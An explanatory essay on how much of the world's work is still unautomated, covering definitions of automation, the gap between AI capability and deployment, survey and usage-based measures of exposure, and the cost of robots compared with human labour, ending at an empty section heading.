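# How much of the world's work is still unautomated, and what that means for the effects of AI

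## What it means for a process to be automated

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Factories automated spinning and weaving long before computers existed, and software has been taking over clerical work in banks, insurers and accounts departments for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of work that machines can do. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can read a contract, write a program or answer a supplier's complaint. Many now work as agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools. But people still do a good deal of work by hand that existing systems could do. Working out how much, and whether the delay makes the world safer or merely poorer, requires a fairly exact definition of "automated".

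### Tasks, processes and records

A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as checking an invoice against an order. A process is a chain of tasks that together deliver something, such as paying a supplier. Labour economists now describe production in much the same way. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) give the example of a smartphone, which takes design, chip-making, assembly, quality control, inventory management and marketing to produce. Different kinds of workers, robots or software can do each of these tasks.

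Automation means that a machine carries out a task in normal operation without a person doing it or approving each case. Engineers have long used a similar definition. *Automation*, a chapter in a 2003 design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes it as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" that a human formerly carried out. A clerk who reads every proposed payment before releasing it is still doing part of the task, even if each one takes only seconds, whereas a clerk who checks one payment in two hundred after the money has gone is auditing an automated task. A task can also be automated for only some cases, as when software clears four invoices in five and a person handles the rest.

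Automation also requires instrumentation, which means recording what happens in a process in a form that software can read and, where allowed, act on. At a minimum, the record has to show which case an event belongs to, which activity took place and when. Even that may not be enough, because an analyst with only completion times cannot distinguish the days an invoice spent waiting from the minutes somebody spent working on it.

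*BPI Challenge 2019*, a public dataset from a multinational maker of coatings and paints, documents a well-instrumented purchasing process. It tracks 251,734 order lines at about 60 subsidiaries through 1,595,923 events, covering 42 types of activity. The events came from 607 human users and 20 automated ones, but these counts do not show how the work was divided, since one program can handle more cases than a whole office. Instrumentation makes automation possible but does not bring it about; this company recorded its purchasing in great detail, and hundreds of people still worked in it.

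### Helping a person and replacing a step

A better drill makes a worker more productive at drilling, but the worker still does the drilling. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish this kind of technology, on empirical grounds, from automation, in which equipment or software takes over the task. Comparing 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, they found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its relative wage fell by 12% and its hours per person fell by 8.2%. In the same framework, tools that make people better at tasks they keep have rather small effects on wages and inequality.

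The same AI product can assist a worker or automate part of the work. A language model that drafts a reply for a clerk to send is assisting the clerk. If the same model sends the reply itself, it has automated that step. Figures on how many people "use AI" combine both uses, so most of them are a poor measure of automation.

Automating a step also tends to create a new one. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) says that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The standard example is aviation, where autopilots have been normal equipment since the 1980s and can land an aircraft in poor visibility. Yet two people still sit in the cockpit, as *The Forces That Shape AI's Uneven Progress* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) points out. They now manage systems instead of flying by hand.

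### Five stages from ability to effect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, set out an influential account of how AI reaches the economy in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of AI methods from innovation (building products with them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use the product) and diffusion, the spread of the technology through society. Each has its own speed limits. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a "long causal chain" from capability to impact. For a single task in a single organisation, the chain comes down to five conditions:

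1. The machine can do the task.
2. It costs less than a person, with installation, upkeep and supervision counted.
3. The organisation has recorded the process and connected it, so that the machine can reach the work.
4. The organisation puts the machine to use.
5. People stop checking each case.

Processing a supplier's invoice is a good test because the work is dull, common and well understood. Someone enters the invoice's details, compares it with the purchase order and the record of what the warehouse received (accountants call this three-way matching), sorts out any differences, gets approval and pays. Thomson Reuters' *Research Report* (2025) cites a benchmark from the research firm Ardent Partners that the average accounts department takes 9.2 days to process a single invoice.

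Current models can easily read an invoice and compare three amounts, but knowing which comparison to make is harder. In the coatings company's records, a year's rent appears as one order line with twelve invoices, each for a twelfth of the value. A line for logistics services may have hundreds of delivery records, while other purchases need none. The system blocks invoices that arrive before the goods until the delivery comes in and a user or a scheduled program lifts the block. A model that does well on clean examples may fail on these cases, a kind of shortfall that Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap.

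Their sharpest example is a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had been predicting sepsis partly from the treatment for sepsis. Models have become far more capable since then, but that does not fix flawed testing, which was the error here. While such doubts about testing remain, the accounts clerk still does every step and the machine runs only in trials.

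**Does it cost less?** Quadient, which sells accounts payable software, puts the cost of handling an invoice manually at about $9.40 in *20 accounts payable statistics highlighting the power of AP automation in 2025*. At that rate, automation can save at most $1,880 a month for a firm with 200 invoices a month and $940,000 for a firm with 100,000, and less if someone still has to supervise. Both firms may need the same work to fit the system to their own suppliers, tax codes and approval rules. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that this final customisation is expensive, and is worthwhile only where a firm or its technology provider can spread the cost over enough work. A small firm may therefore keep processing invoices by hand even though a large firm has automated the task with technology available to both.

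Automating a process depends partly on whether the machine can get the information it needs. *Unlocking growth*, a report from the accounting-software company Sage, defines an e-invoice as structured data that travels between firms and that a machine can process directly. That excludes a PDF sent by email, though most people would call it electronic. Language models have made this less of an obstacle because they can read the PDF, but they cannot read an order placed by telephone or a delivery note in a warehouse drawer. Larger firms keep such records in enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, a shared system for orders, stock and accounts. *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*, in The Brussels Times, reports that 89% of large EU enterprises used ERP software in 2025, compared with 41% of small ones. Some of what the machine needs may not be recorded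 in any system, such as a clerk's knowledge that one supplier always bills freight separately. Where the machine can't get the information, a person has to supply it by re-keying figures, ringing the warehouse or asking a colleague what was agreed.

A process is not automated until the organisation uses the system. A firm can own a capable, affordable, connected system and still have the same three managers review every invoice. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, in which most failures come during or after implementation, not at the decision to adopt. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of firms' ChatGPT use, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment". Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, for related reasons.

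Fear of liability stops some projects. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby, co-head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, says that anyone who might be liable further down the chain "is just stopping the activity". Banks, for example, worry about an agent that buys something a customer never wanted. Surveys can obscure how many firms have stalled at this stage by counting trials together with regular use. xSuite's *The State of AP 2026* (2026) reports that 58% of organisations use or pilot AI in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers. xSuite sells invoice software and co-sponsored the survey, which had a sample of 194 according to Ardent Partners' *The State of AP 2026 Pt. 1* (2026). In a firm at this stage, the software may already have matched the invoice, but a manager still signs it off because the old procedure requires a signature.

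People seem to keep checking invoices even when nothing is wrong with them. Thomson Reuters' *3 AP metrics that matter*, citing Ardent Partners, reports that the best departments flag 9% of invoices for errors, missing information or approval problems, and the rest flag 22%. Quadient's list gives a figure of 14% for flagged invoices, and only 32.6% for invoices that go through with no human intervention. Quadient's two figures imply that roughly half of all invoices have nothing wrong with them but are still handled by a person. That estimate is rough because the two percentages may not describe the same firms, but it suggests that faulty invoices explain only a minority of the human work that remains.

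There are good reasons for much of this checking. Money sent to a fraudster's account is hard to recover, and a clerk can check a payment quickly. In some fields, rules require human control. The FAA standard requires designers to keep the user in command, and forbids relying on automation so heavily that people can no longer run the system by hand when it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that medical diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research often need three to five more years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training before routine use. Even after the accounts department stops checking every case, its staff still settle disputed invoices, confirm changes to suppliers' bank details, audit a sample of cases, and set the limits above which the machine must refer a case to a person.

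The five conditions don't have to be met in this order. A busy office may stop checking the machine's work long before it is reliable enough to justify that. Better models can also make the later conditions easier to meet, as they have done with PDFs, and an agent that can operate old software through its screens may save a firm some of the work of connecting it. But the five conditions mean that we can't predict a model's effects from its ability alone. If a firm's warehouse keeps its delivery notes on paper, a model that matches invoices ten times better than the last one changes very little.

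### The deployment gap and three claims about it

The deployment gap is the difference between the work AI systems could do and the work people actually give them. OpenAI has popularised a related term, "capability overhang", which *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries are capturing from them at scale. The word "overhang" is better reserved for unused ability that could be put to use quickly if the obstacles were removed. Whether the deployment gap is an overhang depends on which stage is holding up deployment. For example, missing records take longer to fix than a missing signature, which someone can supply in an afternoon.

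It is unclear how much of the gap is real. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that OpenAI talks of a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks "clear product-market fit", meaning that most people have no pressing use for the product. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares heavy ChatGPT users with typical ones on the same paid plan and finds that the heavy users draw on seven times as much of the models' reasoning. This difference between users does not establish that the typical user has seven times as much suitable work to hand over, so a sound measure has to start from the work itself.

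Three claims about the gap need testing. The first is that much of the world's work is still unautomated, including work that machines could already do. The second is that this slows both the harm and the good that AI does. This follows fairly directly from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less when laboratories develop it. One objection is that criminals can use a chatbot without waiting for companies to reorganise their work. The third claim is that closing the gap would raise risk, because more would then depend on machines that can fail or be attacked. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models this mathematically for a single firm. If the firm's governance lags behind its AI's capability, the decision to deploy determines both how many openings an attacker has and how much damage a breach does. In that model, a more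 capable system can give the firm reason to deploy less.

This distinction matters to forecasters because AI can gain a capability long before that capability has much effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews a debate about this delay. One side expects regulation, liability and organisational change to delay adoption however capable the systems become, while the other expects sufficiently capable systems to overcome the obstacles to their own deployment. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the month when a model will be able to do an accountant's job but disagree by decades about when accounting will change.

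## How much work machines do today

Nobody directly measures how much of the world's work machines do. Researchers instead ask workers how automated their jobs are, rate what AI could do with a list of tasks, study the logs of AI products, test AI on paid projects, or ask firms whether they use AI. These partial measures range from 2.5% to 94%. Much of the spread arises because the figures are percentages of different things, such as jobs, tasks, projects or firms.

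### What workers report

The longest-running source is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes about 900 occupations. One of its survey questions is "How automated is your current job?" Workers pick one of five answers, from "not at all automated" (1) to "completely automated" (5), though for some occupations an outside expert answers instead. Singulariki's *Degree of Automation*, a compilation of the database's release 30.3, gives an average of 2.08, barely above "slightly automated". Travel agents score highest, at 3.80, and school administrators score lowest, at 1.04. Motorcycle mechanics score nearly as low.

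That average gives watch repairers the same weight as far larger occupations. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, instead weighted each occupation by its number of employees. In SHRM's *Jobs at Risk*, which uses release 29.1 from November 2024, 38.9% of US employment is not at all automated, 23.9% slightly, 24.6% moderately, 10.5% highly and 2.1% completely. Those shares give an average of 2.13, so the weighting makes little difference.

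A score of 2.08 out of 5 doesn't mean "42% automated", because the scale starts at 1 and nobody has defined the distances between the answers. SHRM itself asks what the difference between "highly" and "completely" automated means in quantities. More than a third of the travel agents in the survey chose "completely", which can't be literally true, since people still do the job. Many of the answers are also old. The database's managers update it in waves, and release 29.0 brought new data on working conditions for only 80 occupations, according to O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

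In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) looked for signs that automation had sped up, using 1,505 of these ratings, which covered 832 kinds of job between 1999 and 2019. They found no significant change in the average level of automation, and the most automated kinds of job had not changed either. Pay, employment and two published scores of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs, whereas 25 mundane job features explained about 55%. The best single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. A May 2025 note in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, reports that five more years of data don't change the results much.

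This flat line is hard to take literally, because much banking, shopping and travel booking moved online over those two decades. People's standards may have changed, so that a job they would have called highly automated in 1999 seemed ordinary by 2019. Hanson concedes in his summary of the results that if standards did drift, automation may have increased greatly.

I think the survey, like every measure based on the tasks people do now, also misses much of the automation that has already succeeded. It covers only jobs that people still hold, and when software takes over a task completely, the task tends to drop out of the job and workers stop thinking of it as theirs. An accounts clerk today would hardly count adding up a column of figures as an automated part of the job, though clerks once spent much of their day on it. Such measures are better at showing how far machines have got with the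 work that remains.

SHRM has since run its own survey, in which it asked workers more precisely what share of their tasks is automated. Based on answers from 14,245 US workers in April 2026, SHRM estimates that 20% of wage and salary jobs, or about 31.1 million, are at least half automated. That share is 51.2% in computer and mathematical occupations and 8.9% in personal care. Workers most commonly reported that between 10% and 15% of their tasks were automated.

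SHRM asked separately about tasks done with AI tools, and estimates that in 21% of jobs, at least half of tasks are done this way. That is similar to its figure for automated tasks, but only about a fifth of respondents gave the same answer to both questions. About 43% of respondents reported a larger share of tasks done with AI than automated, as one would expect where AI helps a person who still does the task.

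These are workers' own estimates, and they may be too high. The share of computer and mathematical jobs that were at least half automated rose by nearly 20 points in a year, from 32% in SHRM's 2025 survey. Some of that rise is probably real, but SHRM suggests that workers have also become more aware of the automation around them. SHRM's definition of AI is broad enough that people who work on a computer all day may count most of what they do. Because few people in any one occupation answered, SHRM supplements its estimates with answers from people in similar occupations.

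### What AI could do, and what people use it for

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The best-known ratings for language models come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. It scores a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time the task takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calculates that the scores average 0.94 for computer and mathematical occupations and 0.90 for office and administrative ones.

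Those percentages measure the share of work that AI could help a person do twice as fast, not the share it could take over. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that much of this literature fails to distinguish a machine that performs a task from one that makes the worker more productive or lowers the skill needed. The ratings are also based on language models from early 2023, so they leave out any capabilities gained since.

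Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, published a measure called observed exposure in March 2026 that combines these ratings with records of real use. They count a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Covered tasks get full weight where the use is automated and half weight where Claude is assisting a person. The score for an occupation is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

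An imaginary clerk works 40 hours a week, spending 20 hours keying in invoices, 10 writing to suppliers and 10 settling disputes by telephone. If a language model could double the speed of the keying and the letters but not the calls, the clerk's theoretical exposure, weighted by time, would be 30 hours out of 40, or 75%. If Claude's users have automated the keying but only use Claude to help with the letters, observed exposure would be (20 × 1 + 10 × 0.5) ÷ 40, or 62.5%.

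Massenkoff and McCrory put observed exposure at 33% for computer and mathematical occupations, compared with a theoretical 94%. Computer programmers have the highest figure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers are at 67%. Thirty percent of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations with no measurable coverage.

The difference between 94% and 33% is probably the most quoted estimate of the deployment gap, and some of it is real. Authorising drug refills, for example, got the top score in the 2023 ratings, but Massenkoff and McCrory did not observe Claude doing it. They list legal limits, special software and human verification among the possible reasons why use falls short. But some of the difference comes from how they built the measure. A job would score only 50% even if people used Claude as an assistant on every task in it. The data also cover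 only Claude, so work that people do with ChatGPT, Gemini or other rivals doesn't count.

Other features of the measure push the figure up. A task counts as covered once there is enough of it in Claude's traffic, even if most people who do the task have never used Claude for it. The clerk in the example could have an observed exposure of 62.5% even if their employer has never bought any AI. Similarly, the 75% figure for programmers means that the kinds of task that fill most of their time now appear regularly in Claude's traffic, many in automated form. It doesn't mean that AI does three quarters of the country's programming.

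Still, observed exposure seems to add information that the theoretical ratings lack. For every additional 10 points of observed exposure, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' ten-year forecast of an occupation's employment growth is 0.6 points lower. The relationship is slight, but Massenkoff and McCrory found none with the 2023 ratings alone.

Actual use is far more concentrated than one would expect from these averages. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified a sample of Claude's traffic from November 2025. They found more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations on Claude's website and apps, but the ten most common accounted for 24% of the conversations. Among businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software, the top ten made up 32% of the traffic. Correcting software errors was the most common task in both groups.

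Appel and colleagues also separated automation from assistance. On the website and apps, 45% of conversations were automated, meaning the user handed over a task with little back-and-forth, and 52% were assistance. Businesses' direct connections were mostly automated, and office and administrative work had grown to 13% of that traffic. This suggests that automation is reaching the back office, but these figures are shares of Claude's work, so they don't measure how much of all office work Claude does.

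### Allowing for failure

A machine can be used regularly for a task and still do it badly. Appel and colleagues therefore calculated a second version of coverage, which weights each task by its importance in the job and by how often Claude succeeds at it. If Claude succeeded with 80% of the imaginary clerk's keying and 60% of the letters, the clerk's coverage, weighted by hours, would be (20 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 40, or 55%. Some occupations, such as data entry keyers and database architects, still score high. Others score lower than they did on the first version, because Claude succeeds less often at tasks that would take a person longer.

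The measure of success is the weak point, because Claude judged it from transcripts alone. Appel and colleagues had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, including whether the task had succeeded. They checked their measures against outside benchmarks and found them directionally accurate. But a transcript leaves out what happens after the conversation, such as a supplier sending a letter back or somebody spending an afternoon correcting the figures.

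In a later edition, Anthropic asked users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude in May and June 2026. Across occupations, users' estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

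These respondents are unusual. About 30% work in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% are women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five recorded sessions. People who use AI a lot may know better than others what it can do, or they may have taken it up because it suits their work unusually well. Another possible reason the users' figures exceed observed exposure, according to Anthropic, is that nobody does every task on an occupation's official list. A programmer who never meets clients, for example, has no reason to count client meetings as something AI can't do.

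The same edition shows how much the balance between automation and assistance depends on the product. A typical blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Claude's chat or office products, but only one human instruction in Claude Code, a tool for programmers in which the model works as an agent. The recorded share of automation can therefore rise as people move from chat to agents, even if they ask for the same work.

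### Whole projects

All the measures so far break jobs into tasks, but a machine that can do most of the tasks in a project may still be unable to deliver the project. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests whether AI can deliver whole projects. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

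At its release, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, and companies have since released much better agents, so it shouldn't be used to estimate what AI can do now. It still shows how much success rates depend on whether AI is measured on whole projects or individual tasks. Appel and colleagues judged that, at around the same time, Claude was generally succeeding at the tasks its users gave it. The two findings are compatible, because users choose tasks they expect AI to manage and can correct it as they go, while a project fails if one essential part is wrong.

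The index leans heavily towards design and media projects, and it leaves out work that requires talking to the client or cooperating with a team. It also measures what agents can do in a test. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how much paid work AI does, because clients may not have given any of these projects to a machine.

### How many firms use AI

Most headlines about AI adoption report the share of firms that use AI. The largest American source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national share at 19.8% in early May 2026, with 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg shows that the share in August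 2026 ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

The reported rate of AI use depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service. Both use AI, but only the first clearly met the old definition. When the wording changed, the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled, rising 7.5 percentage points, but not all of that increase was new adoption.

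Official figures elsewhere are similar. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported an average of about 20% for the same year. Eurostat's figure leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which the American figure includes.

Surveys of executives give far higher numbers. Central banks and a university asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% of businesses reported using AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve Board (Allen 2026), compares two US surveys. In the Census survey, 18% of firms were using AI at the end of 2025, while the figure was 78% in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's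 survey of executives.

The Census figure counts firms, while the Atlanta figure weights them by employment, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. This makes a difference because nearly all firms are small and most people work for large ones. Allen gives the distribution:

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of US employment | Share of firms in the Atlanta survey |
|---|---|---|---|
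| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 38.2% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 27.4% |

The share using AI is higher when counted by workers instead of firms, because large firms use AI more. In the Census Bureau's figures for 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms. Large firms are so few that the rate for the others must be about 19.6%. But large firms employ 56% of workers, so weighting by employment gives 0.56 × 37% + 0.44 × 19.6%, or about 29%. The true figure should be slightly higher, since medium-sized firms also use AI more than the smallest ones. JBizNews (2026) reports an employment-weighted Census figure of roughly 32%.

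Weighting raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the 78% figure. Allen argues that differences in firm size and sampling probably explain a considerable share of the gap, but on these numbers most of it must have other causes. In the Atlanta survey, 69.4% of firms used AI even before weighting. Its sample contains many more large firms than the economy does, but that can't fully explain the result, because only 37% of large firms in the Census data use AI.

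Differences in the questions probably explain some of the remaining gap. The Atlanta survey gave executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, image processing and data processing with machine learning, and counted a firm as an adopter if it used any of them. The adoption rate for language models alone was 54%. People reading a list may also remember systems they wouldn't think of when asked about "AI" in general. Allen adds that about a tenth of the Census respondents didn't know whether their firm used AI, and that senior managers may feel some pressure to report that theirs does.

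Neither percentage measures automation. If one team in a company of 10,000 people uses a chatbot, the Atlanta method counts all 10,000 as working for an adopter, so Allen treats the result as an upper bound on workers' access to AI. A household survey that Allen cites found that 41% of the American workforce used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of executives at American firms, describes adoption as "already widespread but shallow". Among the executives in the Atlanta survey, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% for one to five hours. Even five hours is an eighth of a 40-hour week, and people are usually working while they use AI.

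### The rest of the world

Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries, and much of it from the United States. The International Labour Organization estimates that about two billion people, more than half of the world's workers, are in informal employment, without the contracts and social protection of a formal job. The International Telecommunication Union estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were offline. The Census survey covers businesses with employees, so an exact copy of it in another country would still miss a street vendor working alone. O\*NET's list of tasks describes American jobs, and a farm manager in Iowa does very different work from a family growing maize by hand. Much of the work in poorer countries is also physical, and measures built for language models don't cover tractors and robots.

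Records from AI companies cover many countries, but only people who already use the product. Appel and colleagues found that use of Claude per person closely follows national income. Denmark's use was about twice what its working-age population would predict, and they found no sign that countries with low use were catching up between August and November 2025. They suggest that early users in poorer countries tend to be students or technical specialists with a particular application in mind.

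In Anthropic's 2026 survey, respondents in high-income countries put the share of their tasks that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere did. Anthropic suggests that AI may be able to replace more of the work done in poorer countries. That may be true of the people who answered, but we can't infer much about the work of someone in a village without electricity from the work of someone in Lagos who uses Claude every week. The evidence doesn't justify scaling the American figures up or down by income.

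Better surveys would help, but they wouldn't produce a single percentage for the world, because the answer depends on how we weight the work. Suppose the world had only two workers with the same hours, a software engineer earning $100 a day and a farmer earning $2, and a machine did half of the engineer's work and none of the farmer's. Weighted by hours, a quarter of the work would be automated. Weighted by pay, the figure would be 49%, and a survey that counted people whose work is partly automated would give 50%. All three figures are correct, and real differences in pay are large enough that the choice of weighting matters almost as much.

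Estimates of how much work machines do depend even more on the starting date. In rich countries, machines now do most of the work that filled people's days in 1800, when most of humanity farmed by hand and spun its own thread. They do far less of the work people are paid for today, since it consists largely of tasks that machines have not yet taken over.

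## When a machine can do the job but costs more than a person

Many tasks that machines can do stay with people because people do them more cheaply. This is most true of physical work, where somebody has to build, install and repair every machine, but it applies to software too. A machine is cost-competitive if it produces the same output as a person at a lower total cost.

### The price test

A firm that is deciding whether to buy a machine can write the test as an inequality:

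(M + I + U + S + E) ÷ Q < W

M is the machine's purchase price divided by the number of years it lasts, and I is its installation cost divided by the same number of years. U is the yearly cost of upkeep, including power, S is the yearly cost of the people who supervise the machine, and E is the yearly cost of its errors. Q is the amount of acceptable work the machine delivers in a year. W is what the firm would pay people, including benefits, for each unit of that work.

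Suppose, using invented numbers, that a packing machine costs $100,000 to buy and $150,000 to install, and lasts five years. A worker who costs $25 an hour packs 100 boxes an hour, so the labor cost, W, is 25 cents a box.

| | Small workshop | Large warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes a year (Q) | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Machine (M) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Installation (I) | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Upkeep (U) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
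| Supervision (S) | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Errors (E), at 1 cent a box | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| Machine's cost per box | 75 cents | 13 cents |
| Worker's cost per box | 25 cents | 25 cents |

The same machine costs more per box than a person in the workshop but far less in the warehouse, because most of its costs are the same however many boxes it packs. It breaks even at about 308,000 boxes a year. A cheaper machine wouldn't help the workshop much, because the workshop would still pay 55 cents a box even if the machine were free. The workshop would also save on wages only if it could cut the packer's hours, which may be difficult because a packer who works there half the week may also take deliveries.

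Installation is often the hardest cost to estimate from outside. Le Fil Robotique's *Le prix du robot n'est qu'une part du coût complet d'une installation* (2026) describes a thyssenkrupp plant in eastern France where two robot arms tighten bolts on six engine variants, with fewer than 1% of the fastenings done wrong. The engines hang from an overhead conveyor and sometimes sway, so the plant also needed a 3D camera to follow them, a controller to correct the arms' paths, and a specialist firm to integrate the system. The catalogue price of an arm covers very little of this extra equipment and work.

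Published estimates of what a humanoid robot costs per hour range from $2 to more than $35, according to Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* The lowest figure, from the consulting firm Roland Berger, covers energy, software and maintenance but not buying or leasing the robot. Better evidence comes from Agility Robotics, which disclosed the costs of its humanoid warehouse robot, Digit, in a securities filing ahead of a merger. Agility leases Digit for about $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for deployment. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, puts this at about $51 an hour if the robot works one 40-hour shift a week, but $17 if it works two ten-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour, so the leased robot has to run for about 68 hours a week to break even.

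Minevich uses a different figure from the filing, a cost of roughly $400,000 over five years for Agility's next robot. At that cost, the robot works out to about $40 an hour on one shift a day and $20 on two, and it breaks even at around 2,700 hours a year. By either figure, a warehouse that runs one shift a day would lose money on the robot.

Both calculations assume that Digit does as much in an hour as a person. Agility hasn't published how many containers it moves an hour, and Minevich cites a JPMorgan estimate that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. At that rate, even the robot on two long shifts would cost $34 for each hour of human work it replaced and would fail the test. The lease also doesn't cover the time the customer's staff spend watching the robot and fixing problems.

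### The test applied to a whole economy

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to the entire US economy. Anthropic had its Claude models assess about 19,000 tasks from about 900 occupations. They graded each physical task by the hardest setting in which existing robots can do it: none, a space designed for robots (such as an assembly line), an orderly place that people also use (such as a warehouse), or an unpredictable place (such as a street).

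Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours, and robots can do 74% of that work in at least one setting, which is 34% of all working hours. But about two thirds of that 34% is in spaces built for robots, according to *Physical AI*, an investor's newsletter (Palihapitiya, 2026). Only about 11% of working hours are therefore physical work that robots can do in places not designed around them. Robots can do much of the work in driving and warehouse jobs, but little of it in nursing and general repair, even under tightly controlled conditions.

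Anthropic then estimated the annual cost of having robots do as much work as a person, and found that they were cost-competitive for 0.3% of job tasks. Measured by working time, that is the work of fewer than half a million people, based on SHRM's count of about 155 million American wage and salary jobs. One reason the share is so small is that the workers most exposed to robots tend to be poorly paid, so a robot usually has to undercut cheap labour.

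Automating a whole job can cost more than employing a person even when a robot can do the central task. A robot with a camera can weld, but a welder also moves large parts into position, climbs ladders and inspects the finished joint, and each of these tasks needs further equipment. A Korean news report on the study, 최's *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (2026), puts the cost of automating all of this at about five times that of the human welder. Packing is one of the few jobs where robots are already competitive, because they can do 97% of it, which leaves few difficult tasks to add to the cost.

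Like the O\*NET survey, the study mostly misses work that machines have already taken over, such as spot-welding car bodies. That helps explain why robots pass the price test for so little work even though factories already have millions of them. The 0.3% is closer to an estimate of how much work firms could still profitably automate with today's robots than of what robots are worth to the economy.

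### How far to trust a study that a model graded

These figures are estimates rather than workplace measurements. A Japanese commentary, 中村's *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* (2026), notes that Claude analysed the jobs and estimated the working time, the robots' abilities and the costs. Where Claude had no example of a robot doing a task, it sometimes inferred the ability from similar work. Random mistakes would partly cancel out across 19,000 tasks, but a shared bias would not. For instance, a model that has read many press releases about robots might overrate all the robots.

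The cost result is more robust than the method suggests. According to 최's report, a further 20% fall in robot prices would raise the cost-competitive share only from 0.3% to 0.8% of working time. Palihapitiya reports that costs would have to fall by about 70% for the share to reach 10%. So the true share could be 10% today only if Claude had overestimated costs more than threefold across the board, which a few wrong guesses about maintenance wouldn't explain. The 34% figure has no comparable margin for error because it depends directly on the grades.

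A bigger problem with the 0.3% is that a national estimate cannot capture differences between workplaces. As Agility's figures show, the same robot can be far too expensive for one warehouse and a bargain for another that runs day and night. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, counts 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea, 469 in Germany and 152 worldwide. Manufacturers in all these places can buy much the same robots, so wages, factory size and the mix of industries presumably explain most of the difference. Each of these affects whether a robot costs less than a person.

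### Forty years, or four?

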